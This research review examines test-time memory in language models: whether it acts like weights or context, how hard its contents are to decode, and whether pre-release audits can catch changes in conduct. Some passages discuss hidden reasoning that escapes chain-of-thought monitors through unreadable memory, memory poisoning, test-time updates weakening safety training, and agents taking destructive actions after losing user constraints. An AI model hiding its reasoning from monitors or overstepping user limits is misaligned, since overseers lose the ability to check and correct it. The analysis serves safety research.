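1. Is the memory a set of weights or a passing state? The comparison with the KV cache depends on how long the memory lasts and whether its contents can reach the slow weights.
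2. How far can anyone read it? Pessimists assume that its contents are opaque. Optimists can manage without a full reading if they can still measure and retrain the memory, but they need some way to recognise what should be corrected.
3. Can the memory change a model's conduct, and would an audit before release show it? A memory that held only facts such as a grant deadline would raise concerns about privacy and accuracy, but much less concern about refusals or goals. If it can change conduct, the audit would have to include histories long and varied enough to bring those changes out.
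4. Can checks during use take the place of the audit? They would have to be cheap enough to run often, on what may be a separate memory for every user, without teaching the model to pass them.

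## Whether the memory is a set of weights or a passing state

Calling a memory "weights" can mean at least five things: that its numbers multiply inputs as a layer's parameters do, that they come from training rather than use, that they outlast the conversation, that they make up a large share of the model, or that they affect everything the model does. In an ordinary model these properties go together, but a test-time memory can have some without the others. An auditor who learns only that a product's "weights change during use" therefore doesn't know which of the five to worry about.

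### Form, author, size and reach

Form is the weakest criterion for whether a memory is a set of weights, because even a KV cache meets it. *Fast Weights Recurrent Transformer* (Anokhin, Yasafova et al., 2026) describes each attention head's cache as a small network with one hidden layer, with the stored keys as incoming weights, the stored values as outgoing weights, and the softmax between them. Suppose a cache holds the grant deadline, 14, under the key (1, 0) and the report deadline, 20, under (0.6, 0.8). The query (1, 0) produces scores of 1 and 0.6, the softmax turns them into shares of about 60% and 40%, and the head returns 16.4. The calculation would be the same if the keys and values had come from training.

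Anokhin and colleagues also built a model that revises the entries of a fixed-size cache instead of dropping the oldest ones, as a sliding window does. It predicted text better than comparable models with ordinary replacement when the cache had up to 128 entries, though the advantage shrank as the cache grew. An entry in such a cache no longer belongs to one known token, so it is harder to trace than an entry in an ordinary KV cache.

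It is more useful to classify a memory by what determines its values. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) describes an associative memory as a function that the model learns from its input tokens during inference, and applies this description to linear attention, DeltaNet and standard softmax attention. By this criterion, Titans belongs with the KV cache, because users' text determines the contents of both. A pre-release audit can still cover what training produces, such as the update rule.

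A memory's size doesn't determine whether it is weights or state. MemoryLLM's memory pool is about a seventh the size of its Llama 2 model, but that model's KV cache, a passing state, holds more numbers than the pool after 3,840 tokens.

How much of the model a memory affects depends on where its numbers enter the computation. A delta-rule matrix directly affects only its own layer's output, although all later layers then work with that output. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), several layers share one memory. Other designs have no separate memory module. Loo and colleagues cite as examples the end-to-end method and in-place TTT, which rewrites one of the matrices in every MLP block. The matrices these methods rewrite process every token, including tokens unrelated to what the model stored. An operator can restore the matrices' original values but can't simply disconnect them.

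### Persistence is a choice made at deployment

*MoNe* (Cho, Chae and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small fast-weight network to each of the 24 layers of a frozen Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The system reads a document in segments of 512 tokens and updates the fast weights after each one. To answer a question, it passes the question's tokens through the updated networks, and the frozen attention layers use the results as extra keys and values. By then the document is no longer in the model's context. The question doesn't change the memory, whereas in Titans it would.

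The same final memory can serve many questions, and the system can add new text to it without rereading the old text. Going by the published dimensions, the memory consists of about 14.5 million numbers, or 29 megabytes at two bytes each. An operator could delete it after one answer, keep it for one user for a year, or load it for every customer, all with the same equations and slow weights. The memory is a passing state if the operator deletes it after one answer, but loading it for every customer makes it a part of the product that no auditor has seen.

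MoNe found a single hidden item in 128,000 tokens of text 96% of the time. The same Qwen model found it 28% of the time with the text in its prompt and 89% with a search tool. The comparison gives MoNe an advantage, because Cho and colleagues trained its fixed parts on examples of the same task, and 128,000 tokens is four times the length the Qwen model can normally handle. At 32,000 tokens, the model with the text in its prompt scored 94% and MoNe scored 100%. Cho and colleagues have not yet tried larger models or natural documents.

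Other kinds of memory offer the same choice. Servers already save KV caches for text that many requests share. A developer could also fine-tune all of a model's weights for one customer's project and delete the result that evening.

The architecture does limit how long the memory's contents survive as new material is written. Loo and colleagues measured how much of the accumulated change their 1.3-billion-parameter ParaTTT model keeps from one token to the next. The median layer keeps 96%, so old contents lose half their strength about every 17 tokens. The slowest-decaying layer keeps 99.8%, a half-life of about 350 tokens. Parts of a layer may retain material for longer than its median suggests, but an operator who saved this memory after a long conversation would probably preserve mostly the end of the conversation.

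A memory made of weights need not be permanent or shared. In the published design of Titans, the slow weights stay fixed and each sequence can have its own memory. *Remember*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM whose author disclaims any expertise in machine learning, instead describes Titans as modifying the weights of the trained model, and raises the question of how a model could coherently combine what it learns from many people at once. That problem arises only if an operator lets many users write to one memory. In that case, the column's comparison with DNS cache poisoning, in which an attacker plants false entries in the internet's address system, would be apt.

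The table applies the five criteria to six kinds of memory. "Yes" means that the memory resembles ordinary weights.

| Memory | Form | Author | Persistence | Size | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache | Yes | No: users' text | No: usually one session | Varies: grows with the text | Partly: through attention |
| Delta-rule matrix | Yes | No: users' text | No: usually one sequence | No: 0.14% in Qwen3.5 9B | Partly: through its own layer |
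| Titans | Yes | No: users' text | Open: the operator decides | No: about 1% added in Titan-Llama | Partly: through the memory module |
| MemoryLLM | Partly: attention turns the vectors into keys and values | No: users' text | Open: lasts across updates but fades | Partly: about a seventh | Partly: through attention |
| Saved MoNe memory | Yes | No: users' text | Yes | No: about 3% | Partly: through attention |
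| Full fine-tune | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An operator can change how long the memory persists without changing the model, so an auditor needs to know the architecture, who shares the memory, and when the operator resets it.

### The case that the inner loop is attention

In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue that the inner loop is a kind of attention. If they are right, that strengthens the view that test-time memory is another form of context. They studied LaCT, which updates its memory in large chunks, as a language model and as a system that renders new views of a scene. They also studied ViTTT, an image classifier.

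If the inner loop stores values under keys, fitting the values more closely should help. Liu and colleagues gave trained models extra gradient steps per update, which lowered the inner loss but made the models worse at their tasks. They then trained new models with gradient ascent in the inner loop, so that each update worsened the fit, and these models did about as well as the originals.

In other models, they replaced the query with the key when reading the memory. This changed little, although in standard attention it would be very damaging because each token would mostly retrieve itself. They also plotted the keys and queries of a trained view-rendering model and found that the two groups barely overlapped, so the queries used to read the memory were unlike the keys it had learned from.

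| Version | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | New views, image quality in decibels (higher is better) | Image classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |
| Only the last memory layer updates | 15.93 | 25.97 | 79.63% |
| Reduced to plain linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

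They explain these results with a theorem. Suppose the memory ends in a linear layer W with no bias, and write φ for all the layers before it, so that the memory computes Wφ(x). It takes one gradient step for each key. By the chain rule, the step changes W by an outer product gφ(k)ᵀ, where g is the learning rate times the direction in which the output should move to lower the loss. After t tokens, the output is

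oₜ = (W₀ + g₁φ₁(k₁)ᵀ + … + gₜφₜ(kₜ)ᵀ) φₜ₊₁(qₜ)

This has the form of linear attention, with φ(k) as the key, g as the value and φ(q) as the query. Momentum only changes how much each g counts. Gradient ascent flips the sign of every g, which the rest of the network can learn to undo. Extra steps at test time hurt performance because they produce a different operator from the one the model trained with. Replacing the query with the key is harmless because φ changes between the write and the read, so the same vector can still produce a distinct key and query.

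The theorem covers memories that learn to bind keys to values. Liu and colleagues exclude end-to-end training, in which they include Nested Learning. They expect the theorem to apply to Titans and ATLAS but did not test either because no official code was available. The theorem does not include a forgetting gate, but a gate that shrinks W would only shrink the older terms in the sum.

The algebraic argument is weaker for LaCT itself, because LaCT applies Muon's orthogonalisation to the accumulated change, whereas the rewritten formula applies it to each token's term separately. The operation is nonlinear, so the two generally give different results. The query still reads the final matrix linearly, but the matrix is no longer a sum with one term per token. Removing orthogonalisation raised perplexity from 15.97 to 16.80, the largest effect of any step in the reduction to linear attention.

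### How much the word "linear" buys

In ordinary linear attention, each token adds a term vkᵀ to the memory, and an operator who knew the token's v and k could later subtract that term. In the theorem, however, the features φ change as the memory learns, as their subscripts indicate. If the user's deadline had never been in the text, the memory would have stored every later token under slightly different features. Liu and colleagues concede in an appendix that the output is then no longer a simple weighted sum over the history. Only the last step of the read remains linear.

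The same algebra also describes some ordinary training. A language model with a separate linear output layer, trained by plain gradient descent, fits the formula if training examples replace tokens. Its output layer is a sum of one outer product per example, applied to features that have changed throughout training. Nobody would call the finished model's parameters a passing state for that reason. The theorem describes the form of the computation, so it doesn't answer the questions of author, persistence or reach.

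The experiments support the comparison with context better than the theorem does. When only the last memory layer updates, the features φ stay fixed, and the design is much closer to linear attention with learned features. That version scored best on all three tasks, so changing the features seems not to have helped these models.

Loo and colleagues found a case where changing the features does help. They trained two-layer models to track whether a sequence had contained an odd or even number of ones so far. On sequences of 256 symbols, Gated DeltaNet answered correctly 63.3% of the time, compared with 97.6% for ParaTTT, whose features change. Some other linear designs can also solve this task, so Gated DeltaNet's result doesn't show a general limit of linear memory. The gap was small on ordinary text, with perplexities of 26.6 for Gated DeltaNet and 25.5 for ParaTTT at 340 million parameters.

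Liu and colleagues also judged their language models by perplexity, which can stay low in a model that has lost its long-range recall. LaCT's sliding attention window may also account for much of its performance. When Loo and colleagues trained LaCT without one, its perplexity was 463, compared with about 25.5 for the published design. They caution that this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of the window. But a model that relies heavily on its window could tolerate strange changes to its memory. The objection is weaker for the image-recognition results, where accuracy measured the task directly.

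### What happens when the memory of a trained model changes

In *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, Hu (2026) answers the argument from gradient ascent. LaCT and ViTTT use a dot-product loss, which rewards the memory for producing an output that points in the same direction as the value. When the memory is a single matrix, a gradient step on this loss is the additive write. For the grant deadline, gradient ascent stores −14 instead of the 14 that descent would store. If a later layer multiplies by −1, the model still gets the right date.

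Hu proves that this symmetry also holds for deeper memories with a linear, bias-free last layer. Every such model that uses ascent has a matching model that uses descent and gives identical outputs. We would therefore expect similar scores after retraining from a memory that stores dates, so those scores can't show that nothing is stored. Linear attention stores values under keys, so the same mechanism can be both attention and memory.

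The symmetry doesn't extend to the squared-error loss in TTT-Linear, where the update includes the memory's current prediction, as in the delta rule. Hu took two released TTT-Linear models and altered their updates without retraining, then measured perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*:

| Change to the update | 760 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
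| Prediction term removed | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| Prediction term removed, size of each write matched | 13.13 | 11.66 |
| Memory frozen | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Gradient sign reversed | 2,595.69 | 1,530.27 |

Freezing the memory more than quadrupled perplexity, so these models depend heavily on writing to it. This test is harsh because the other layers had trained alongside a memory that kept changing. Removing the prediction term raised perplexity by only about 3%, and matching the size of the writes made little difference. The error-correcting part of the update therefore has a modest effect on this text. The remaining update still depends on the memory's current weights through a normalisation step, so it may also correct some errors.

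Reversing the sign ruined both models, but this doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, because they had retrained theirs. Hu did retrain one small classifier in both directions with a squared-error loss. It reached 79.5% accuracy with descent and 70.4% with ascent, which suggests that the direction can matter when the loss includes a prediction.

Neither paper tested whether a memory can replace an outdated fact. Hu's measurements give some reason for concern, because in a plain delta rule the typical step sizes in the trained layers would correct between about 0.1% and 4% of an error at each write. If the user moved the grant deadline from the 14th to the 21st, one write at 4% would change the stored value to 14.28. The real layers are more complicated than the plain rule, so Hu doesn't treat this as an estimate of how fast they revise facts. MoNe's loss has no prediction error, and Cho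 and colleagues tested it only on finding and counting things. A saved memory that receives a correction might keep both dates.

### What this means for the three views

These results support the comparison with context most, but only for some designs. If only the last layer of a memory changes, and the operator clears it after each sequence, an audit that includes long documents tests much the same kind of process as an audit of a model with linear attention. The argument doesn't apply to end-to-end training, Hope or Google's sleep framework, or to a memory that the operator saves and shares, even when the equations are the same.

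For pessimists, the findings weaken the inference that a model whose memory takes gradient steps is still being trained in the ordinary sense. A gradient step on a key-value loss may only mix the text's features in a way that the outer loop has already fixed. The result could still do harm, since text in a prompt can also change what a model does. Nor do the findings make the memory's contents easier to read. The inner loss is a poor guide to them, because it rose in the models that used gradient ascent while their performance held up.

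Optimists are right that developers can copy a memory, reset it or restore an earlier version, whatever the inner loop turns out to be. Their claim that developers can also retrain a memory that goes wrong looks less secure. The models did worse when Liu and colleagues added extra update steps of the usual kind, and they broke down when Hu reversed the updates. The surrounding layers depend on a memory written in a particular way. Further training might correct one behaviour but damage other abilities, so a developer would have to test the whole model again.

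A more direct experiment would give one model the same history as text in its prompt, in a memory it had just written, and in a memory that had since taken in thousands of other documents. The history would contain a fact, a later correction and an instruction about how to answer. Testers would ask all three versions the same questions, including many unrelated to the history. If the memory is context in another form, the new memory should produce much the same answers as the prompt, and the older one should differ mainly by having forgotten things. If the answers to unrelated questions changed more as the number of writes grew, but didn't change when the same documents were in the prompt, that would favour the view that the memory acts like weights. Repeating the test with only the last memory layer updating would show whether the changing features are responsible. The tests should include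 Titans, because Liu and colleagues' account of it is still only a prediction.

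## How far the contents of the memory can be read

Someone reading a memory may want to know what it stores, which input that came from, or how it will affect the model's behavior. Suppose an assistant tells a user that a grant application is due on the 20th, when the right date is the 14th. The user wants to know which date the memory holds. An engineer wants to find the sentence that caused the mistake. A safety team wants to know whether the same memory will affect answers to other questions, including ones nobody has asked yet.

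Anyone can read a text note, and the software can record which conversation it came from. The note's effect on the model is harder to predict. The note "prefers quick answers" is clear, but a reader can't tell from it whether the model will now skip a safety check. To find out, someone has to run the model with and without the note.

The contents of a KV cache can be recovered easily, even without the transcript. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes an algorithm that reconstructs a whole prompt from a transformer's hidden state at the last token, and concludes that any system that stores such states holds a "functionally lossless copy" of the user's input. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered the input of a small, old model, GPT-2, from its last layer. They recovered nearly all the words that carry content, and most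 of their errors were in common function words.

| Where the information is | What it stores | Which input put it there | What it will make the model do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text notes | Anyone can read it | Easy, if the software logs the source | Only by testing |
| KV cache | Recoverable from the transcript or the numbers | Each entry belongs to a known token | Only by testing |
| Test-time memory | Partly, by questioning or decoding it | By replaying a logged history | By testing, though formulas predict some small effects |
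| Slow weights | Partly, by questioning the model | Very hard without retraining | By testing, which the audit has already begun |

### Why mixing makes a memory hard to read

A test-time memory keeps no separate entries, so a reader has to work backwards from a total. Suppose a two-dimensional additive memory stores the grant deadline, 14, under the key (1, 0) and the report deadline, 20, under (0.6, 0.8). The memory then holds (26, 16). When the user mentions a meeting on the 5th, the layer stores 5 under (0, 1), and the memory becomes (26, 21).

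An analyst who knows all three keys still can't recover the dates. If g, r and m stand for the grant, the report and the meeting, the memory supplies only two equations:

g + 0.6r = 26

0.8r + m = 21

The true dates (14, 20 and 5) fit, but so do 20, 10 and 13, and infinitely many other combinations. Two stored pairs would have had a single solution. If the analyst also knows that the values are days of the month, and so whole numbers from 1 to 31, only five combinations remain. Knowing what the memory could contain greatly narrows the possibilities, but in this case it isn't enough to identify the dates.

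The sum also doesn't show the order of the writes. An additive memory looks the same whether the user moved a deadline from the 14th to the 21st or from the 21st to the 14th. A delta-rule memory, however, depends on the order. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the final state of such a memory as the result of an ordered series of optimisation steps. At full write strength, storing the grant and then the report gives (20.96, 9.28), while storing the report first gives (14, 16). An engineer comparing these numbers would not guess that both memories came from the same two facts.

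Deeper memories are also harder to read because a write can change what the memory returns for everything stored earlier. Suppose the first layer of a two-layer memory turns the grant's key into a feature of strength 1, which the last layer multiplies by 14. A later write about the user's holiday changes the first layer, and the same key now produces that feature at strength 0.8. The memory returns 11.2, but the last layer still holds 14, so anyone who examines only that layer would get the answer wrong. Titans also uses momentum, so each change to its memory combines the effects of the current token and several earlier ones.

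### What an operator knows in advance

An engineer can rebuild a test-time memory as it stood after any token if the operator has logged its history, because the developer knows its starting value and update rule. That history is much shorter than that of the slow weights, which are trained for months on trillions of tokens. Almost nobody could repeat that training to see where one fact came from.

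The engineer can also leave a sentence out and replay the rest. Suppose the delta-rule memory has stored the grant and then the report, and so holds (20.96, 9.28). Replaying the history without the grant gives (12, 16). The difference, (8.96, −6.72), is what the grant sentence contributed to the final memory. The grant's original write was (14, 0), so the report's write changed the grant's trace as well as adding its own. Reading the difference with the grant's key returns 8.96, so about two-thirds of the original value of 14 remains.

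In a real model, removing a sentence also changes the keys and values that other layers compute from later text. Only a full replay captures this, and each replay takes as much compute as reading the history again. Methods that need less compute estimate the contributions from a single run. *LaTIM* (2025), for example, rewrites Mamba's computation so that researchers can break down an output by input token, much as they do with attention.

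A logged history shows everything that could be in the memory, but not what the memory still holds. The log also has to include the model's own output, since designs such as end-to-end test-time training learn from that too. An operator who deletes conversations to protect users' privacy can no longer replay them.

The delta-rule memory in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 is tiny compared with the rest of the model, which also makes it easier to read. But it consists of 768 matrices, and an analyst may need a separate dictionary for each.

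### What researchers have managed to read

Researchers often use two techniques, probing and patching. In probing, they train a small model to predict some fact from a network's internal numbers. In patching, they replace some of those numbers with others and see whether the network's output changes. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that probing shows what information is present, while patching can show whether the network uses it.

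It is hard to tell what a memory contains by looking at its raw values. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared the states of a Mamba model after each of ten sentences on unrelated topics. In the first eight dimensions, the states differed only in the fourth decimal place.

Researchers can read the same kind of state by using the model's own weights. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) worked out how a simplified, single-layer Mamba does an artificial recall task. The model sees pairs such as "A 6 B 3 C 7", then a key such as "B", and has to answer "3". A short convolution joins each token to the one before it, so that "3" arrives with "B", and the layer adds the product of the two to its state. The model gives every token a direction nearly at right angles to the others, which keeps the interference between pairs small.

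Koren and colleagues then multiplied the state by the matrices that the model uses to turn tokens into queries and to turn values back into tokens. This produced a table with one column for each possible key and one row for each possible value. The state had no visible pattern before this multiplication, but the table closely matched the true list of pairs.

They also worked out how large a state has to be for reliable recall. The number of values it holds must grow in proportion to

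number of facts × logarithm of the vocabulary size

Doubling the number of facts therefore doubles the memory required, and squaring the vocabulary size also only doubles it. Decoding works because the possible contents come from a limited list, as with the days of the month. A memory in the middle of a large language model stores context-dependent vectors that may not correspond to single words, so this kind of table would probably be much less clear.

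Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, studied the memory of a released language model, Qwen3.5 0.8B. Young ran 5,000 web passages through the model and trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting states. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a dictionary of patterns and describes each state as a combination of a few of them. Each pattern had the same form as a write in a delta-rule layer, the product of a key direction and a value direction. One pattern appeared at punctuation beside list numbers, and another at fragments of names the text had just introduced.

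To test the patterns, Young replaced one of the model's own writes with the best-matching pattern and let the model continue. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, the final predictions were closer to the original ones than when the write was deleted. But a replacement can pass this test and still lose most of what the write contributed. This happened in layers 1 and 17, where the typical error after replacement was more than 70% as large as after deletion. In layer 9, it was 37% as large.

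Young was more successful at predicting what a small added write would do:

change in a token's score ≈ G × (w · q) × (v · u)

Here G is the share of the write that survives the forgetting gates, w and v are the write's key and value directions, q is the later query, and u is the vector the model uses to score the token. For eight patterns that Young checked, the formula typically explained 98% of the variation in the measured effects. It works best when later keys barely overlap with w.

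The effects of a memory are hard to read in advance because the formula includes q, which comes from text the model hasn't seen yet. An analyst can calculate how a write will affect the answer to a given question, but not how it will affect the answer to every question a user might ask.

When Young retrained the dictionary from different random starting points, fewer than 1% of the patterns reappeared, so two auditors could describe the same memory in quite different terms. On a layer of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the replacement test did no better than chance, which Young attributes to how the autoencoder was trained. The method may improve, but it hasn't yet worked reliably, even on a model small by current standards.

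Finding one part of a model that contributes to a behaviour doesn't rule out others. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, looked for the parts of Mamba-2 that make it react strongly to boundary tokens such as line breaks. Disabling the heads that a probe identified had the expected effect, but disabling an almost entirely different set had as much effect or more. An engineer who cleared only the parts of a memory that a probe had identified could therefore leave the behaviour in place.

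### Tracing writes between layers

*Universal Test-Time Training* (October 2026) has some of the most careful tests of which writes a memory's output depends on. Its main design shares one pool of fast weights across all layers, while the comparison model gives each layer its own. Both language models have 124 million parameters and 12 layers. They read text in eight chunks of 4,096 tokens and update the memory between chunks.

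The researchers tested whether the first layer's reading of the memory in the last chunk depended on what deeper layers had written earlier. They calculated how much that reading would change if they slightly altered the keys, values and step sizes of each earlier write. They checked 77 places, one for each of 11 deeper layers in each of seven chunks. In the shared design, all 77 had some influence on the reading in every one of 300 documents. In the comparison model, none did, as expected from the mathematics.

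Influence in this sense can be tiny, so they also removed writes and measured the damage. Freezing the shared memory raised the loss by 0.008 on 1,024 documents, or about 0.8% higher perplexity. That is far less damage than Hu found in TTT-Linear, probably because this model predicts ordinary text mostly from its attention window of 4,096 tokens.

The effect was clearer in a model that draws new views of an object from earlier images. Attention in this model can't reach the other images, so all information about them has to pass through the memory. The researchers cut each of the 64 routes from a writing layer to a reading layer, one at a time, and tested the model on 1,019 objects. Cutting the route from layer 8 to layer 3 lowered image quality by 0.69 decibels, while cutting any route from a layer to itself lowered it by at most 0.06 decibels.

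These tests help identify which layers and chunks of input put something in the memory, but they don't reveal what the writes contained. They also show that when layers share a memory, inspecting them one at a time can miss the source of a problem, because what layer 3 reads may depend mainly on layer 8.

### Titans and the limits of asking

No published study seems to have decoded the memory of a trained Titans model. Behrouz and colleagues measured how well the design performs, as did Di Nepi and colleagues in their reimplementation, but neither group tried to recover the contents of a memory from its weights. The work on Mamba and delta-rule layers may not carry over, because both keep their memory in matrices, while Titans normally uses a deeper network.

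The remaining method is to ask the model questions. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports an experiment with small Titans memories that learned 10, 25 or 50 facts. The training loss indicated that they had stored every fact. But the models got between 0% and 40% right when they had to complete a statement freely, and between 45% and 85% on multiple-choice questions. The paper promotes a rival system based on exact lookup, and its Titans models were very small, so the figures may not apply to larger ones. Still, the results matter to auditors because they suggest that a memory may contain something the model fails to produce when asked.

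An analyst could feed stored keys directly into the memory. But Liu and colleagues found a mismatch between keys and queries, so the outputs may not be the ones the model uses.

### Opaque serial depth

An unreadable memory may hold the results of reasoning as well as facts. Many current models work through hard problems in a chain of thought, which is text they write before answering and which a monitor can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) offers a way to measure how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down.

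Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations between one readable point and the next, where each calculation needs the result of the one before. Calculations that can happen at the same time don't add to it. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Since the same function can often be computed in several ways, the definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large model, so the published figures are upper limits.

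In an ordinary transformer, information can move up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but it can return to the bottom layer only as a written token. If people can read the tokens, the count of consecutive steps hidden from them restarts at each token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that this count can be at most 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. The limit is 11,662 at the model's maximum length, and doubling that length would add only 20.

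Other designs lose this property to different degrees. In the table, L is the number of layers and D is the size of the activations.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Transformer with readable chain of thought | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers | (L + T) × log D |
| Reasoning in vectors instead of words | L × (number of reasoning steps) × (log T + log D) |
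| Lasting memory that people can't read | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

The last row follows because the model can build on its own memory in a loop. Suppose it reads its memory, works on a problem for 10,000 steps and writes the result back without putting it into words. The next day it starts from that result and adds 10,000 more. After 100 rounds, the memory may contain the outcome of a million sequential steps, none of which appeared as text. Neither the size of the model nor the length of any one conversation limits the total. An auditor could calculate a limit from the number of rounds, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be too high to give any assurance. If the model had written its result as a note in plain language, the count of steps would have restarted each day.

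Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, apply a stricter version of the measure to particular designs. Delta-rule layers increase depth only moderately because, although they normally run one token at a time, an equivalent parallel calculation is much shallower. Test-time training increases depth substantially because each gradient step can carry unreadable information from one part of the text to the next. Sheffield and colleagues are most concerned about designs such as end-to-end test-time training, in which the outer loop trains the model to make its own updates useful later. In principle, such training could teach a model to use those updates to store the results of reasoning it never wrote out.

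Which layers can read each memory also matters. If each layer has its own memory, information can pass through many updates but still moves only upwards through the network. In the shared design of *Universal Test-Time Training*, the bottom layer can read what the top layer wrote in the previous chunk. Over eight chunks, a chain of calculations could pass through all 12 layers eight times, or 96 layers in total.

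All of this concerns what a design permits, and none of these papers shows a trained test-time memory carrying out hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider most test-time training much less worrying than models that reason directly in vectors. They also discuss a version of the measure that would ignore very slow loops, such as those that take one step per day or week. The count can be misleading. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, about 12,200 steps come from repeatedly normalising just 16 numbers at a time, which could hardly amount to a plan.

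The result also depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that produces text by revising a whole block up to 48 times. Its opaque depth is up to about 48 times that of a single pass if people can't read the intermediate versions, but only 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma model if they can. Similarly, a reliable method for decoding a test-time memory would restore a limit on its opaque depth.

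### Cartridges and other memories with a known source

Some stored activations don't need decoding, because people know which text they represent. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the example of Cartridges, which are trained caches. The numbers in a Cartridge are unreadable, but anyone with access to the documents it represents can read those instead.

From this, a reader can learn which input the memory came from and what it could contain, but not which details survived the compression or how they will affect the model's answers. A tester could investigate both by asking the same questions with the Cartridge loaded and then with the documents in the prompt, and comparing the answers. A tester can't do this with a slow-weight memory, because its source is the entire training set.

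A Cartridge also avoids the loop that makes opaque depth unlimited, as long as the model only reads it. Most designs that update themselves during use do not meet this condition. MemoryLLM is an intermediate case, because an operator can label its vectors by source, but traces of earlier passages carry over through each update. As updates accumulate, any single passage explains less of what is in the memory.

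## Whether memory can change conduct, and whether an audit before release would show it

A model with test-time memory computes its response from three things:

conduct = f(W, M, x)

W stands for the slow weights, M for the memory at the moment a request arrives, and x for the text the model has in front of it. Conduct is what the model does with the request, such as refusing it, checking with the user first or taking a risky shortcut. The update rule U produces the memory from one input after another:

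Mₜ = U(W, Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

*Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) also separates a memory state that changes with the input from parameters that stay fixed. Apart from any randomness, such as MemoryLLM's random deletions, the memory's state depends only on its starting state M₀, W and the history.

An auditor can examine W, U and M₀ exactly as they will ship. But M depends on user histories that don't exist until after release, so the auditor can only sample it, mostly from short test conversations.

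### How many histories a test budget covers

If a short test uses 2,000 tokens, an auditor with a limit of a billion tokens can run 500,000 such tests. A user who exchanges 20,000 tokens a day with an assistant produces 6 million in 300 days, so the same limit allows only 166 histories of that length.

| Length of each history | Histories the budget covers | Failure rate that a clean result can't rule out |
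|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 500,000 | 0.0006% |
| 100,000 tokens | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 6 million tokens | 166 | 1.8% |

The last column uses a standard formula. If a share p of all histories leads to harmful conduct, the chance that n randomly chosen histories all look harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is still 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 166 clean results, up to 1.8% of long histories could still lead to harm, or about 18,000 of a million users.

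The number of possible histories is far larger. If every day were one of ten kinds, 300 days would allow 10³⁰⁰ different histories. Auditors don't have to try them all, because many histories should leave the model behaving in much the same way. But before release there are no real histories to sample, so auditors have to invent them. The figures in the table hold only if the invented histories resemble the ones the model has after release.

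### Recall or conduct

A thin sample would matter less if the memory affected only what the model can recall. No published study appears to have tested whether filling a Titans or MemoryLLM memory changes a model's refusals, honesty or caution. Pan and Behrouz, Cho et al. and Di Nepi et al. tested abilities such as recall and prediction.

In the closest result, Bennett and colleagues' version of MemoryLLM could learn to refuse certain questions. But they had trained it to follow instructions about what to remember, so the result is little evidence of whether conduct changes without such instructions.

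The design of Titan-Llama gives a reason to expect that it might. Pan and Behrouz start from the fact that the output of attention splits into two parts:

output = λ × (contribution of earlier text) + (1 − λ) × (contribution of recent text)

Here λ is the share of attention that goes to the earlier text. In Titan-Llama, the memory's output replaces the earlier text's contribution, and a learned gate replaces λ. The earlier text in an ordinary prompt may include instructions, examples and a user's objections, all of which can affect what the model does next. A memory that replaces this text should pass on some of those effects. It needn't pass on all of them, because Pan and Behrouz trained it to help predict the next token and found that training it to imitate attention worked badly. The model's conduct may still change even when its slow weights are frozen, because the layers above the memory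 receive different inputs.

A failure of recall can also change conduct. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes agents whose software summarises a conversation when it outgrows the context window. The summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and the agent then goes ahead without asking. The paper cites real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after losing a user's constraints this way. A memory with a forgetting gate could lose the same instruction, and the loss would be harder to notice because there would be no summary to read.

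### Harmless training and weaker refusals

Much of the evidence about learning and safety comes from fine-tuning. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reviews studies in which as few as ten adversarial examples compromised a model's safety training. Training on harmless instruction datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly, also weakened it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats this as forgetting, in which new training disturbs parameters that safe behaviour depends on. Chan gives the example of GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model. Training on a small collection of web text turned it back into something like a base model, which continues text and has not learned to act as an assistant.

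Researchers have proposed two explanations that would matter to an auditor. One is that models tend to revert towards the behaviour they learned in pre-training. The other is that safe models occupy a "basin", a region of weight settings with a sharp edge. If the basin account is right, a model could drift for some time with no visible change in its refusals and then abruptly lose them, so a good result at one checkpoint would be weak evidence about the next.

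Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that test-time updates can weaken a model's safety training. They updated the main model's parameters rather than a separate memory module, so their findings apply most directly to designs that rewrite part of the main network, such as end-to-end test-time training, Hope and SELF-PARAM. In Titans, the slow weights that carry the safety training stay intact, so the memory could override that training but couldn't erase it.

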